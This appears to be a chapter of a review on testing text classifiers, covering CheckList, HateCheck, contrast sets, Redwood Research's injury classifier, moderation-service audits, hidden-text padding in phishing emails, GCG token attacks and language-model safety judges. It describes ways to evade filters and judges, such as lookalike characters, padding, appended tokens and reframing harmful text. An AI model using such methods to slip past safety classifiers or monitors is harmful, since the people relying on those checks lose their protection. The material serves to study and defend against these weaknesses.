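To find such errors, a tester needs edits meant to change the label, and the new correct label for each. Huang and colleagues suggest discarding edits with high similarity scores here, rather than low ones, since they may have changed too little. But if the sentence encoder gives high scores to edits that reverse the meaning, this filter would remove some of the best test cases. People can supply the new labels more reliably, as experts do when they write contrast sets, which pair a text with a slightly edited version that usually has a different correct label.

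## Failures found by human testers and hand-written test suites

A human tester usually starts from a guess about what the classifier hasn't learned. For example, a tester who suspects that a sentiment classifier ignores "not" can write "The food is not poor" and check whether the classifier labels it negative. An attack instead starts from a text that the classifier labels correctly and tries edits until the label changes.

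Text written by a human tester doesn't have to resemble any existing text. The tester decides on the correct label while writing, so no filter is needed to guess whether an edit changed it. Testers can also use edits that are meant to change the label, which adversarial attacks rule out. However, someone has to think of a weakness before they can write a test for it.

### CheckList

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, turned such guesses into a procedure called CheckList. It starts from a list of capabilities that most language tasks require, such as handling negation, names, typing errors and the order of events. For each capability, the tester writes up to three types of test:

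- A minimum functionality test is a set of short, simple texts with known labels, such as "I didn't love the food" for negation.
- An invariance test changes something that shouldn't matter, such as the name of a city in a tweet to an airline. The classifier fails if its prediction changes.
- A directional expectation test makes a change with a known effect. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet shouldn't make its sentiment score more positive.

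Invariance tests resemble attacks, but they don't search for the most harmful edit. Both invariance tests and directional tests work on unlabelled texts, because they only compare two of the classifier's outputs.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the sentiment services that Microsoft, Google and Amazon sold in late 2019, along with BERT and RoBERTa classifiers trained on film reviews. The table gives percentage failure rates for six of the tests.

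| Test | Example | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing error | "thanks" → "thakns" | 5.6 | 10.2 | 10.4 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| Different place name | "Cuba" → "Canada" | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Negated criticism | "The food is not poor." | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| Changed opinion | "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it." | 41.0 | 36.6 | 42.2 | 18.8 | 11.0 |
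| Negation at the end | "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| Negated praise with a detour | "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." | 98.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 74.0 | 30.2 |

The typing errors and changed place names, which are edits an attack could make, caused far fewer failures than the harder kinds of negation. Some of the gap comes from the scoring, because a classifier failed an invariance test only if its label changed and the probability moved by more than 0.1.

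Ordinary test data had given little sign of the trouble with negation. BERT was 91.5% accurate and RoBERTa 93.9% on the film-review sentences in SST2 that contain a negation. Those sentences, like the reviews that BERT still classified correctly after Xu and colleagues deleted "never", probably contain other clues to the label.

### What one template covers

Writing hundreds of sentences by hand is slow, so CheckList uses templates. One of its negation tests has the form

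I {NEGATION} {POSITIVE VERB} the {THING}.

A tester might supply "didn't" and "can't say I" as negations, "love" and "like" as verbs, and "food", "flight" and "service" as nouns. The software combines them in every way, which gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 sentences, from "I didn't love the food" to "I can't say I like the service". All 12 are negative, so the tester has to choose the label only once. Ribeiro and colleagues used longer lists, and Google's service failed on 76.4% of the sentences.

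The failure rate depends on what is in the lists. If a classifier handles "didn't" but not "can't say I", it fails on 6 of the 12 sentences, or 50%. If the tester adds four more negations that the classifier handles, the failure rate drops to 6 of 36, or 17%, though the classifier hasn't changed. So the 76.4% doesn't measure how often Google's customers would have encountered the error. A perfect score would also be hard to interpret, because the sentences are near-copies of each other and so the 3/n bound for random samples doesn't apply.

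The template also leaves out every sentence with a different structure. RoBERTa failed on only 2.6% of sentences like "The food is not poor", and a tester who stopped there would have concluded that it had learned negation. But it failed on 30.2% of sentences with a few neutral words between the negation and the praise. None of these templates covers "I wish it was good", which expresses disappointment without a negative word. Ribeiro and colleagues hadn't thought of that example, which came from the Microsoft team responsible for the company's sentiment service.

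That team spent about five hours with CheckList, came up with roughly 30 tests, and had time to implement about 20 of them. They found many bugs they hadn't known about, although Microsoft already tested the service on its own negation benchmark.

A controlled study shows more clearly where the benefit comes from. Eighteen people with experience in language processing each spent two hours testing a BERT classifier that judges whether two questions are duplicates. One group got no help, the second got the list of capabilities, and the third got both the list and the template software. The table gives averages per person.

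| Help given | Tests | Sentences or pairs per test | Capabilities covered | Bugs worth fixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8 | 7.3 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| List of capabilities | 10.2 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| List and templates | 13.5 | 198.0 | 7.8 | 6.2 |

The list alone accounts for most of the extra bugs found. Templates multiplied the number of cases per test by about 40 but added less than one bug per person. With six people in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance. The unaided testers seem to have needed ideas for what to test more than they needed additional test cases.

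### HateCheck

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) got many of their ideas for *HateCheck* by interviewing 21 employees of 16 non-governmental organisations who deal with online hate at work. They also reviewed earlier research. One interviewee complained that moderation systems flag people who quote a hateful post to criticise it. That complaint led to two of HateCheck's 29 tests.

Eighteen of the tests contain hateful texts, and 11 contain harmless texts that resemble them. Together they have 3,728 short texts. Five people labelled each one. If fewer than four agreed with the intended label, Röttger and colleagues dropped the text and all others from the same template.

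They tested two BERT classifiers, trained on different collections of tweets, and two commercial moderation services, Perspective (from Google's Jigsaw unit) and SiftNinja (from Two Hat). The table shows their accuracy in per cent.

| Texts | BERT, Davidson data | BERT, Founta data | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negated hate, such as "No Muslim deserves to die" | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
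| Counter-speech that quotes hate | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| Counter-speech that refers to hate | 29.1 | 29.8 | 18.4 | 79.4 |
| Slurs reclaimed by the group they target | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 |
| All harmless texts | 36.0 | 48.5 | 48.2 | 86.6 |
| All hateful texts | 75.5 | 65.5 | 89.5 | 9.0 |

SiftNinja scored 96.2% on negated hate because it labelled nearly every text harmless, and it caught only 9.0% of the hateful texts. Perspective made the opposite error on these tests and labelled harmless texts hateful, probably because the name of a group next to a violent word triggered that label. Perspective would have looked good on a test of only hateful texts, as SiftNinja would have on a test of only harmless ones.

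An attack that negated a hateful sentence would have missed these errors, because it counts an unchanged label as correct.

The averages hide large differences between individual slurs and between groups. The BERT classifier trained on the Davidson data got 39.5% of the reclaimed slurs right overall, but it got 89.5% right for one word, 100% for another and 0% for the other three. It also labelled only 34.9% of the texts about women correctly, compared with 69% to 74% for each of the other six groups, although the templates differed only in the name of the group.

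The two BERT classifiers scored almost the same on test data from their own collections (70.8 and 70.3 out of 100). But on neutral statements such as "We are a group of [group name]", one was 20.6% accurate and the other 58.7%. They share an architecture, so the difference probably comes from their training data.

HateCheck deliberately leaves out some of the hardest cases. Röttger and colleagues started with 59 possible tests and kept only those with clear labels. This excluded humour, because people disagree about when a joke is hateful. They also left out texts that only make sense as part of a conversation. Most of their tests isolate one feature, so a classifier could pass separate tests for slurs and profanity and still fail on a sentence with both.

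The suite also covers only English. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends it to ten languages but drops reclaimed slurs, because most of those languages have no direct equivalent. Native-speaking experts wrote the 36,582 cases in Multilingual HateCheck by hand, according to *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023). *SGHateCheck* (2024) adds tests for Singapore in Singlish, Mandarin, Malay and Tamil. It has 28 tests for Singlish but only 21 each for Malay and Tamil.

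### Contrast sets

Hand-written sentences tend to be much shorter and simpler than real texts. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, avoided this by starting from the test sets of ten existing datasets. Experts, mostly the people who had built the dataset, changed each text slightly so that the correct label usually changed too. For example, they changed "fails miserably to create any meaningful connection" in a film review to "creates a deep connection".

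BERT was 93.8% accurate on the original IMDB reviews and 84.2% on 488 edited ones. The edits barely affected people's accuracy, which was 94.3% before and 93.9% after.

Gardner and colleagues also measured consistency, the share of sets in which the classifier labels every version correctly. Each IMDB set is one pair of reviews, and BERT's consistency was 77.8%, so it made at least one error on 22.2% of the pairs. Its error rates of 6.2% on original reviews and 15.8% on edited ones add up to 22.0%. If both rates hold for these pairs, BERT almost never mislabeled both reviews in a pair, and nearly all its failures came from giving both the same label.

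Gardner and colleagues had the experts write the edits without looking at a classifier's output, so that the tests wouldn't be biased towards the quirks of one model. For most datasets an edit took one to three minutes, or about 17 to 50 hours for 1,000 examples. Gardner and colleagues point out that such tests have only "negative predictive power", meaning that a failure reveals a weakness but a pass doesn't show that the classifier has learned the rule, because nobody can write every possible variation.

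### Rounds of testing against a live classifier

In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) let testers see the classifier's output. Twenty trained testers wrote about 10,000 entries in each of four rounds, trying to make a RoBERTa hate-speech classifier mislabel them. After each round, the researchers added the latest entries to the training data and trained a new classifier, which the testers attacked next.

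| Round | How the testers worked | Entries that fooled the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Invented their own texts | 54.7% |
| 2 | Used a list of known weaknesses | 34.3% |
| 3 | Took inspiration from real hateful posts | 27.8% |
| 4 | Did the same, each with one target group | 27.7% |

A better classifier explains only part of the fall in the error rate after round 1. From round 2 on, half the entries were contrast-set edits, which probably fooled the classifier less often because the testers wrote them without seeing its output. But the testers also became more skilled, so Vidgen and colleagues think the error rates may understate the classifier's improvement. For the same reason, the classifier may have kept improving between rounds 3 and 4, even though the rates were nearly identical.

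The researchers held back a tenth of each round's entries for testing. The next table gives each classifier's macro F1, a score out of 100 that averages the results for the two labels and reflects both missed hate and non-hateful entries labeled hateful.

| Classifier attacked in | Round 1 entries | Round 2 entries | Round 3 entries | Round 4 entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 44.8 | 54.4 | 66.1 | 60.9 |
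| Round 2 | 90.2 | 66.1 | 62.9 | 60.9 |
| Round 3 | 91.4 | 77.1 | 77.0 | 74.8 |
| Round 4 | 92.0 | 78.0 | 75.9 | 76.0 |

The round 1 entries became much easier to classify once a classifier had trained on similar ones. The second classifier scored 90.2 on them, but the testers still fooled it with a third of their new entries, and it did no better than the first classifier on the round 4 entries. A developer who kept testing on the round 1 entries would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

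Some of this drop in errors would happen without any retraining. Suppose two classifiers each mislabel 10% of texts and their errors are unrelated. If testers collect texts that the first classifier mislabels, the second will mislabel only about 10% of them. Real classifiers share many errors, so the drop is usually smaller, but a collection of one model's mistakes still tends to make the next model look like a bigger improvement than it is.

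Retraining adds to the effect because testers repeat themselves. Some wrote the same sentence repeatedly, changing only the group it named, and a classifier easily learns such a pattern. Vidgen and colleagues banned these templates after round 2. They also found that the classifier scored substantially lower on texts by testers whose writing was not in the training data, so it had partly learned how particular people write.

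On HateCheck, accuracy rose from 60% for the first classifier to 95% for the last. This is better evidence of a general improvement, since other people wrote those texts. The evidence isn't fully independent, though, because the list of weaknesses that testers received in round 2 includes many that HateCheck also tests.

As the classifier improved, the testers also agreed less on the correct labels. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement with a maximum of 1, was 0.815 for the original entries in round 2, 0.55 in round 3 and 0.52 in round 4. Some of the later "errors" may therefore be borderline texts that a reasonable person would label as the classifier did. The work took four months and cost £16 an hour for each tester. It also needed two experts to oversee it and a website that ran the classifier as people typed.

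### Redwood Research's injury classifier

Redwood Research, an AI safety group, tried to make a classifier so reliable that testers could no longer find serious failures. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a language model that continues short pieces of fan fiction. The classifier had to block any continuation in which a character is injured. Injuries stood in for catastrophic errors, where even one is unacceptable.

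The researchers set the classifier to block any text that it rated as more than about 0.2% likely to describe an injury. This also blocked about a quarter of harmless texts, but the quality of the stories suffered little because the language model could generate another text each time.

Contractors first looked for failures by hand. Ziegler and colleagues then had GPT-3 paraphrase those failures, and finally gave the contractors a tool that highlighted the words with the largest gradients. When a contractor clicked on a word, the tool listed plausible substitutes, starting with the one that lowered the injury score the most. HotFlip and BAE work similarly, but here a person chose the edits and made sure the story still described an injury. The researchers trained the classifier on the results of all three methods.

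The table gives the average number of minutes that a contractor needed to find one failure, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Classifier | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 20 (16–24) | 13 (12–14) |
| After adversarial training | 44 (31–67) | 26 (24–29) |

Adversarial training doubled the time contractors needed to find a failure, but it had no visible effect on ordinary texts. In a random sample of 100,033 texts, people found 2,447 injuries. The classifier missed two of them before adversarial training and two afterwards. Before that training, a contractor with the tool could find a failure in 13 minutes, even though the classifier missed fewer than one in a thousand of the injuries in the sample. The sample was also too small to show a difference between the two versions.

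It is hard to estimate how many failures remain from the minutes contractors took to find one. If that time doubled, half the failures could be gone, or just as many could remain in places where these contractors didn't look. It also matters which failures they found. Contractors tended to submit borderline cases, especially against the trained classifier, such as a story that only implied somebody's father had died earlier.

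Later that year, Ziegler wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022) that the classifier wasn't robust and that the tone of Redwood's original announcement had been too positive. After the paper came out, a colleague used the tool to write a continuation that begins "His eyes exploded, and he died instantly". The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of describing an injury, low enough to let it through. Finding this example took about 40 minutes, which isn't directly comparable with the contractors' 26 minutes because the colleague was looking for something much more blatant.

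Ziegler suspects that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of texts made with the tool. Many contractors had found a simple trick and used it repeatedly, and the team had updated the classifier only once while collecting these examples. He recommends collecting examples and updating the classifier in many small rounds, so that each trick stops working soon after somebody finds it. He also thinks the model was too small to learn much from the roughly 6,000 adversarial examples. Since poor training choices could explain the results, he doesn't treat the project as proof that adversarial training fails.

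### Tests written with language models

Language models can suggest some of the ideas for tests and write most of the text. CheckList used RoBERTa to suggest words for its templates. AdaTest, a later tool, has a language model propose whole tests and topics while a person decides which outputs are wrong. The survey *LLM-based NLG Evaluation* (2024) reports that AdaTest made people five to ten times more effective at finding bugs.

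Testers can find more bugs without finding more kinds of bug, and the most promising tools for finding new kinds are those that suggest new topics. *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023) presents AdaTest++, which displays topics as a tree so that the tester can see which areas are still empty. In the paper's example, a sentiment classifier wrongly labels four of six sentences about sanitation workers as negative. Synonym attacks aren't designed to find that error, but the example doesn't show whether the person or the language model thought of the topic.

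A language model working from an existing list of test categories can add new wordings but hardly any new kinds of failure. *GPT-HateCheck* (2024) uses GPT-3.5 to write new texts for HateCheck's categories and target groups, and a second model to check whether each text fits its category. This should produce more varied sentences than templates, but the new tests will usually miss any weakness that HateCheck's designers overlooked.

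The same is true of *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets* (2025), in which Gemini 1.5 Pro edits sentence pairs from SNLI. The set has 3,000 examples, 500 for each of the six possible changes between SNLI's three labels. That would have taken Gardner's experts at least 50 hours. People checked a random 10% of the examples. Even if all 300 had been correct, about 1% of the full set, or 30 examples, could still be mislabeled.

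*AutoTestForge* (2025), another attempt to automate CheckList, lists three problems with the original: it uses resources inefficiently, its templates are complex to design, and it has difficulty capturing how capabilities interact. A language model could help with the interactions, for instance by writing sentences that combine negation with a change of opinion.

The main obstacle to testing without people is labeling the texts. Ziegler and colleagues tried to train a language model to write texts that the injury classifier would get wrong. They had no automatic way to tell whether a text described an injury, so they rewarded the model for texts on which two classifiers disagreed. The resulting texts were repetitive, and often one classifier had raised a false alarm rather than the other missing an injury. The researchers argue that if a language model could label such texts better than the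 classifier, it could replace the classifier. This argument is weaker for a bank that runs a small classifier on every message to save money, because the bank could afford to use a much larger model to label a few thousand tests.

### Estimating how many weaknesses remain

None of these methods directly measures how many kinds of failure remain undiscovered, but a rough estimate is possible if two testers work separately. Suppose one finds 20 kinds of failure, the other finds 15, and five are on both lists. The second tester has found a quarter of the first one's failures. If the second tester also found a quarter of all kinds of failure, there are about 60 in total, of which the two have found 30.

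The calculation assumes that the testers find failures independently, but people who read the same research and use the same checklist tend to have the same ideas. The Microsoft team's tests covered many of the functions that Ribeiro and colleagues had already tested. Such overlap makes the estimate too low. If the two testers shared ten failures instead of five, the estimate for the same classifier would fall from 60 to 30.

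## Evidence from deployed classifiers and from classifiers built on large language models

Most of the experiments so far attacked small classifiers the researchers had trained themselves. Outsiders know much less about a company's classifier, because they usually can't see its training data, the rules for cleaning up text before classification, or the date of the last update. CheckList and HateCheck found that commercial services fail on negation and quoted hate speech. Other audits have tested such services on edited messages and large collections of comments.

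### Metamorphic tests of moderation services

Metamorphic testing checks whether a program's outputs for two related inputs are related in the expected way. CheckList's invariance tests work like this.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested moderation services in this way in *MTTM*, basing their edits on what real users do. Three annotators read 2,000 messages from sources such as Twitter and the Chinese shopping site Taobao. They judged 1,476 toxic and thought the writers of 121 had altered the text on purpose to get past moderation. From these messages the researchers derived 11 kinds of edit, which they applied mostly to words typical of toxic texts. They didn't use a service's output to choose the words.

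The table gives the percentage of edited abusive texts that each system no longer flagged. Google's service is Perspective, and the research model is a BERT classifier.

| Edit | Google | Baidu | Huawei | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookalike characters | 19.4 | 28.0 | 75.9 | 91.2 |
| Inserted symbols | 57.1 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 88.9 |
| Split words | 68.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 85.6 |
| Abbreviations | 83.9 | 22.7 | 63.4 | 88.9 |
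| Words in another language | 57.7 | 38.0 | 76.3 | 84.1 |
| Added harmless sentence | 41.7 | 24.7 | 0.0 | 4.6 |

The research model's results did not reliably predict those of the commercial services. The model missed most texts with inserted symbols or split words, while Baidu's service caught all of them and Huawei's nearly all. Wang and colleagues think this is because the companies' software cleans up the text before classifying it, and they cite a Baidu patent that describes rules for doing so. The research model did well on texts with an added harmless sentence, but Perspective missed two in five of them.

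The companies' columns aren't directly comparable. Judging by the sample sizes, Google's service received English texts and the two Chinese services Chinese ones.

These rates also exclude every text that a service missed before any edit. Huawei's service flagged only 598 of the 1,515 abusive texts in its sample and missed the other 61%. Perspective flagged 1,306 of 1,633 abusive texts but only 168 of 537 sexual ones. Some of these misses may reflect policy, since a company can define abuse more narrowly than the people who built the dataset. Even so, a developer who measured only the effect of the edits would overlook most of the abusive texts that Huawei's service missed.

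False alarms are probably less of a problem here than with synonym attacks. Two annotators gave 1,100 edited texts an average rating of 4.51 out of 5 for still being toxic.

Wang and colleagues couldn't retrain the commercial services, so they retrained their own BERT classifier, adding 300 edited texts that had fooled it. Its error rates on the individual edits fell from 12–76% to 0–5.9%, and its accuracy on ordinary texts barely changed. But, as in most retraining experiments, the tests used the same kinds of edit as the training, and apparently the same short list of words.

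### Error rates on larger collections

Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent about five million queries to five commercial services. They measured error rates in March and April 2024 and again in June and July, and the results were consistent. The next table gives percentages for two of their four datasets. Civil Comments contains openly hateful comments, and SBIC contains many texts that express hate indirectly, for example through stereotypes.

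| Service | Civil Comments: harmless texts flagged | Civil Comments: hateful texts missed | SBIC: harmless texts flagged | SBIC: hateful texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5 | 8.1 | 12.9 | 25.1 |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4 | 1.8 | 50.3 | 22.4 |
| Microsoft Azure | 20.4 | 28.1 | 32.0 | 42.0 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1 | 25.6 | 9.0 | 53.4 |
| Perspective | 3.3 | 20.9 | 21.8 | 55.0 |

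Every service missed more than a fifth of the hateful texts in SBIC, and Perspective and OpenAI's service missed more than half, even though nobody had edited these texts to fool a classifier.

Hartmann and colleagues also found that the services relied heavily on group names. In ToxiGen, a dataset of mostly machine-written statements, Google's service labelled 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people as toxic, although only 200 were. The services also over-flagged reclaimed slurs and replies that criticise hate speech, two problems that HateCheck had found in Perspective in 2020.

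The error rates don't transfer directly to a real website, because about half the texts in the test collections are hateful. Suppose 1% of a site's comments are hateful and Amazon's rates on Civil Comments hold there. Out of 100,000 comments, the service would catch 919 of the 1,000 hateful ones and flag 7,425 of the 99,000 harmless ones, so about 89% of the flagged comments would be harmless. The real figures could be worse, because Hartmann and colleagues kept only the Civil Comments texts on which all annotators agreed.

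The services return scores, and some of the errors come from the threshold a site sets for acting on them. On ToxiGen, Perspective missed 75.4% of the hateful texts but flagged only 1.2% of the harmless ones. Its scores ranked a random hateful text above a random harmless one about 83% of the time, so a lower threshold would have caught many more hateful texts but also flagged more harmless ones.

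Audits of services also go out of date. Perspective processed 500 million requests a day in 2021, but the service's last day will be December 31, 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. After that, nobody outside the company will be able to repeat these tests. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) draws lessons from the closure for researchers, many of whom had used the service's scores to measure toxicity.

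General-purpose language models are among the possible replacements. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested both these and models built for moderation on reclaimed slurs. Agreement with human judgements was low for both kinds of model, though the annotators also found the task difficult. Adding definitions to the prompt improved some judgements and made others worse.

### Phishing emails padded with hidden text

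Real adversaries don't have to follow the rules of research attacks. In *Prompt injection attacks don't look like what you're seeing* (May 2026), Bertiger and Wescott of the email security company Sublime Security described two phishing emails that contained long passages of hidden, harmless text. One used the small print of an Adidas newsletter, and the other used more than 300 words from a romance novel. The recipient would see only the scam, but a program that reads the email's source code would also process the hidden text.

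A made-up filter shows why this might work. Suppose it gives every word a suspicion score between 0 and 1 and blocks an email if the average is above 0.5. It blocks a 40-word scam with an average score of 0.8. If the sender adds 360 hidden words with an average of 0.1, the email's average falls to (32 + 36)/400 = 0.17, and the filter lets it through. Real filters are more complicated, but padding can still dilute the evidence they use.

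No synonym attack would make this edit, and a sentence-similarity filter would probably reject it because the two source texts are so different. But the recipient sees no change, so the correct label stays the same. Similarity filters compare the texts the classifier reads, which is a poor substitute for comparing what people see.

Sublime's system caught both emails. Wescott told IT Brew, "We did not see it work", though he could imagine a situation where it would. He had seen "a few dozen" unique cases in the week of the interview. This is evidence that adversaries try such edits, but not that the edits succeed.

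Experiments on added text give mixed results. Wang and colleagues got 41.7% of abusive texts past Perspective by adding one harmless sentence, but this never worked on Huawei's service. *Evaluating Adversarial LLM Rewriting Attacks* (2026), a university poster, tested a phishing detector that caught 99.7% of unedited phishing emails. The detection rate fell to 95.9% when harmless words were added at the start, 99.0% when they were added at the end, and 88.0% when a language model rewrote the email. None of these tests used hidden passages as long as those Bertiger and Wescott found.

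### What incident reports leave out

Hidden text in email is common and older than these two cases. Using more than a year of data starting in March 2024, Cisco Talos' *Too salty to handle* found it far more often in spam and other threats than in legitimate email. Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* reported in July 2026 that the company had detected more than a million phishing emails of this kind since April.

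Such a count leaves out undetected emails, and nobody knows how many emails the attackers sent. Barracuda would announce the same million detections whether attackers sent 1,010,000 emails and its filters missed about 1%, or attackers sent two million and its filters missed half. The companies that publish these counts also sell email security, so they have a commercial reason to stress both the threat and their success in catching it.

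Later summaries can make the evidence look stronger than it is. The OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026) is an incident record about the same announcement. According to its AI-generated summary, defences "fail to detect the threats effectively", but Barracuda's count of a million includes only emails that it detected.

Microsoft (2026) describes in more detail a campaign that placed invisible characters inside finance words such as "funding". Microsoft had already written a rule to detect those characters for another purpose, and it found the campaign with that rule. The rule matched about 21,000 messages on February 8, 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day. At its peak, the campaign sent 2.37 million messages in a day, and it continued to use the characters heavily until mid-May.

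Parts of Microsoft's system that didn't depend on spotting the invisible characters, such as checks on the sender's reputation and on links, flagged more than 99% of the messages. An email can therefore fool the part that reads the text and still not be delivered. At the peak, the rest could still have been up to about 24,000 messages a day, though the rule for invisible characters may have caught some of those.

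Even a count of delivered emails wouldn't show that the edit had helped, because the filter might have missed the same emails without it. A company can check whether the edit helped by running each email through its filter with and without it. ActiveCampaign, the marketing platform that the senders had abused, told Microsoft that it had done this and that its moderation system gave the same verdicts both times. ActiveCampaign gave no figures.

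### Model size and the attacker's budget

BERT has far fewer parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) than the language models that companies now use. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested how much a model's size affects its robustness. They turned Pythia models (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 models (0.5 to 14 billion) into classifiers by training each on 20,000 labelled examples. The six tasks included detecting spam, rating film reviews and judging whether a chatbot's reply was harmless.

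The attacks appended 10 or 25 tokens (words or fragments of words) to each text and searched for the ones most likely to cause an error. The strongest attack, GCG, used gradients to choose the tokens, much as HotFlip does. The original text stayed intact, so these edits are more like the padded emails than like synonym swaps. The researchers checked a sample by hand to make sure the added tokens hadn't changed the correct label.

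A larger model was sometimes much harder to fool. GCG fooled the smallest Pythia model on almost 100% of film reviews and the largest on less than 20%. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Size made no difference on the simple task of comparing the lengths of two words. The results for Qwen2.5 were also mixed. A developer therefore can't assume that a classifier is robust because it is built on a large model.

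Adversarial training helped more reliably. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attacks' success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computation in total.

The protection carried over to some new attacks. Classifiers trained against GCG also resisted BEAST. Both attacks add a short string of tokens, but BEAST is weaker and doesn't use gradients. When Howe and colleagues inserted the tokens shortly before the end of the text instead of at the end, the larger models kept most of their protection and the smaller ones kept less. When they put the tokens at the beginning, no model reliably resisted the attack.

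The attacks also succeeded more often the more computation they used, both before and after adversarial training. Howe and colleagues plot this on scales where a steady trend is a straight line:

log₁₀(s/(1 − s)) = a + b × log₁₀(C)

Here s is the success rate, C is the computation spent on the attack, and a and b depend on the classifier and the attack. A larger b means that extra computation helps the attacker more.

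A test at one small budget can't reveal b. The table shows two made-up classifiers that look identical in such a test.

| Attack budget | Success rate with b = 1 | Success rate with b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Small test | 1% | 1% |
| 10 times as much | 9% | 3% |
| 100 times as much | 50% | 9% |

A developer who stopped after the small test would report a 1% success rate for both classifiers. An adversary with 100 times the budget would fool one of them on half the texts. Running the attack at several budgets shows whether the success rate is still rising, but not exactly where it will stop, because the trend may change and the rate can't exceed the share of texts that have a flip in the candidate set.

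Howe and colleagues also compared the computation needed for attack and defence. For a model of a given size, doubling the computation used for adversarial training raised the computation an attacker needed to keep a 2% success rate, but less than doubled it. The attacker therefore has the advantage if both sides keep doubling. Larger models take more computation to attack relative to their training, and if that trend continues, defence could eventually need less computation than attack. This is a long extrapolation, because the largest model in the adversarial training experiments had 11.6 billion parameters.

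### Classifiers that only need a prompt

Many developers now give a large language model a text and ask it to choose one label from a list, instead of training a classifier. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 models this way on requests to a digital assistant. Among the 28 models with reasonable accuracy, writing everything in lower case had no measurable effect. Swapping neighbouring words lowered accuracy by 2.2 percentage points on average.

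Random typing errors lowered accuracy the most, and a model's accuracy on clean text didn't predict how much it would lose. Qwen2-7B-Instruct, the most accurate model on clean text, lost nearly nine times as many points as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The study used 500 requests and one random set of edits, so small differences between models could be due to chance. It also didn't search for harmful typos, and the exhaustive checks on small classifiers suggest that a search would find many more failures.

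*From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the choice of test can matter. Sultana and colleagues used GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, both from 2024, to detect spam, hate speech, toxic comments and fake news. An older attack, PromptAttack, which has a language model make typos, synonym swaps and paraphrases to a fixed recipe, succeeded on at most 1.15% of texts. Their own attack had a language model rewrite each text over up to eight rounds, taking the classifier's latest answer into account. Against GPT-4o, it succeeded on 47% to 97% of texts, depending on the dataset, and cost about 7 cents per text.

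It is less clear how many of those successes are valid, because the researchers also used a language model to judge whether each rewrite was similar enough to the original. On the two spam datasets, a simpler version of the attack had a higher success rate against Llama-3-70B than the full version did. The researchers read the results and found that many of the rewrites were short fragments of the original message that Llama had still scored as highly similar to it. A fragment of a spam message may no longer be spam, so part of that higher success rate probably comes from rewrites that are not valid adversarial examples.

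### Language models as judges of other models' outputs

A bank could use a large language model instead of a small classifier to check its chatbot's replies. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that such judges are generally poor at spotting problems in advice on regulated subjects such as finance, and better with explicit harms such as violence. The study measured how consistent the judges were with themselves and with each other, without a set of correct answers. If two judges give opposite verdicts on the same reply, one of them must be wrong, but judges that agree could both be wrong.

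Language models can also change their verdicts when the text hasn't changed. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026) sent the same cases to several judges more than once. The general-purpose language models changed between 4.0% and 8.6% of their verdicts, while Llama Guard 3, a specialised classifier, changed none in one of the tests. If a judge changes 8% of its verdicts on unchanged text, a 5% success rate is not evidence that an attack works against it.

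A search makes this problem worse because it queries the judge repeatedly and stops at the first flip. Suppose a judge gives the wrong verdict on a random 8% of queries. After 20 queries, the chance of at least one wrong verdict is 1 − 0.92²⁰, or about 81%, even if none of the edits has an effect. Real judges are probably inconsistent mostly on borderline texts, so the figure would be lower for clear cases. A tester can reduce the error by submitting the original text and each apparent flip several more times.

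Some edits have effects far larger than this noise. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing only the style of a model's answers could raise a judge's miss rate on harmful answers by up to 24 percentage points. Deliberate attacks made some judges miss every harmful answer.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) left the harmful text unchanged and put harmless text or a new framing around it. At least one of four such additions reversed the verdict in 57% to 100% of the cases that three small prompted models had judged correctly, though the 100% comes from only 16 cases. For a classifier trained specifically for this job, the figure was 3.4%.

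The specialised classifier can be hard to sway with added text and still be inaccurate. The 3.4% covers only harmful texts that it had already recognised. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested what appears to be the same classifier on answers from different models. In one comparison, its accuracy was as low as 45% on one model's answers and no higher than 58% on another's, so it can be wrong about half the time on the kind of answers it has to check.

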